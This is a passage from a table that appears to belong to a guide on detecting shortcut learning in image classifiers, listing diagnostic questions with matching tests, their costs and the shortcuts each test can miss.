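| Does it use the source of the images? | Score each source separately | Almost none, if the sources are on record | Shortcuts within a single source |
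| Does it still work where the feature no longer predicts the label? | Test on data from elsewhere | Collecting and labelling new images | Shortcuts that also hold in the new data |
| Does it need the object or the background? | Region noise test, or a change of background | A mask for each image | Cues present in both regions |
| Does it need shape, texture or colour? | Suppress one at a time | A few standard image filters | Whether the information belongs to the object |
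| Is a sensitive attribute readable from coarse or fine detail? | Train networks on filtered images | Labels for the attribute and several training runs | Whether the original model uses the attribute |
| Would a noise test detect this kind of shortcut? | Plant a similar one and compare pass rates | Training at least 20 networks | Shortcuts unlike the planted one |
| Could there be a shortcut that nobody has thought of? | ShortcutProbe, then a direct change to whatever it suggests | New labelled images and a retrained final layer | Shortcuts that cause no mistakes on those images |
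| Does the model tolerate sensor noise? | Whole-image noise test | A few runs of the model on the test set | Which features the model uses |
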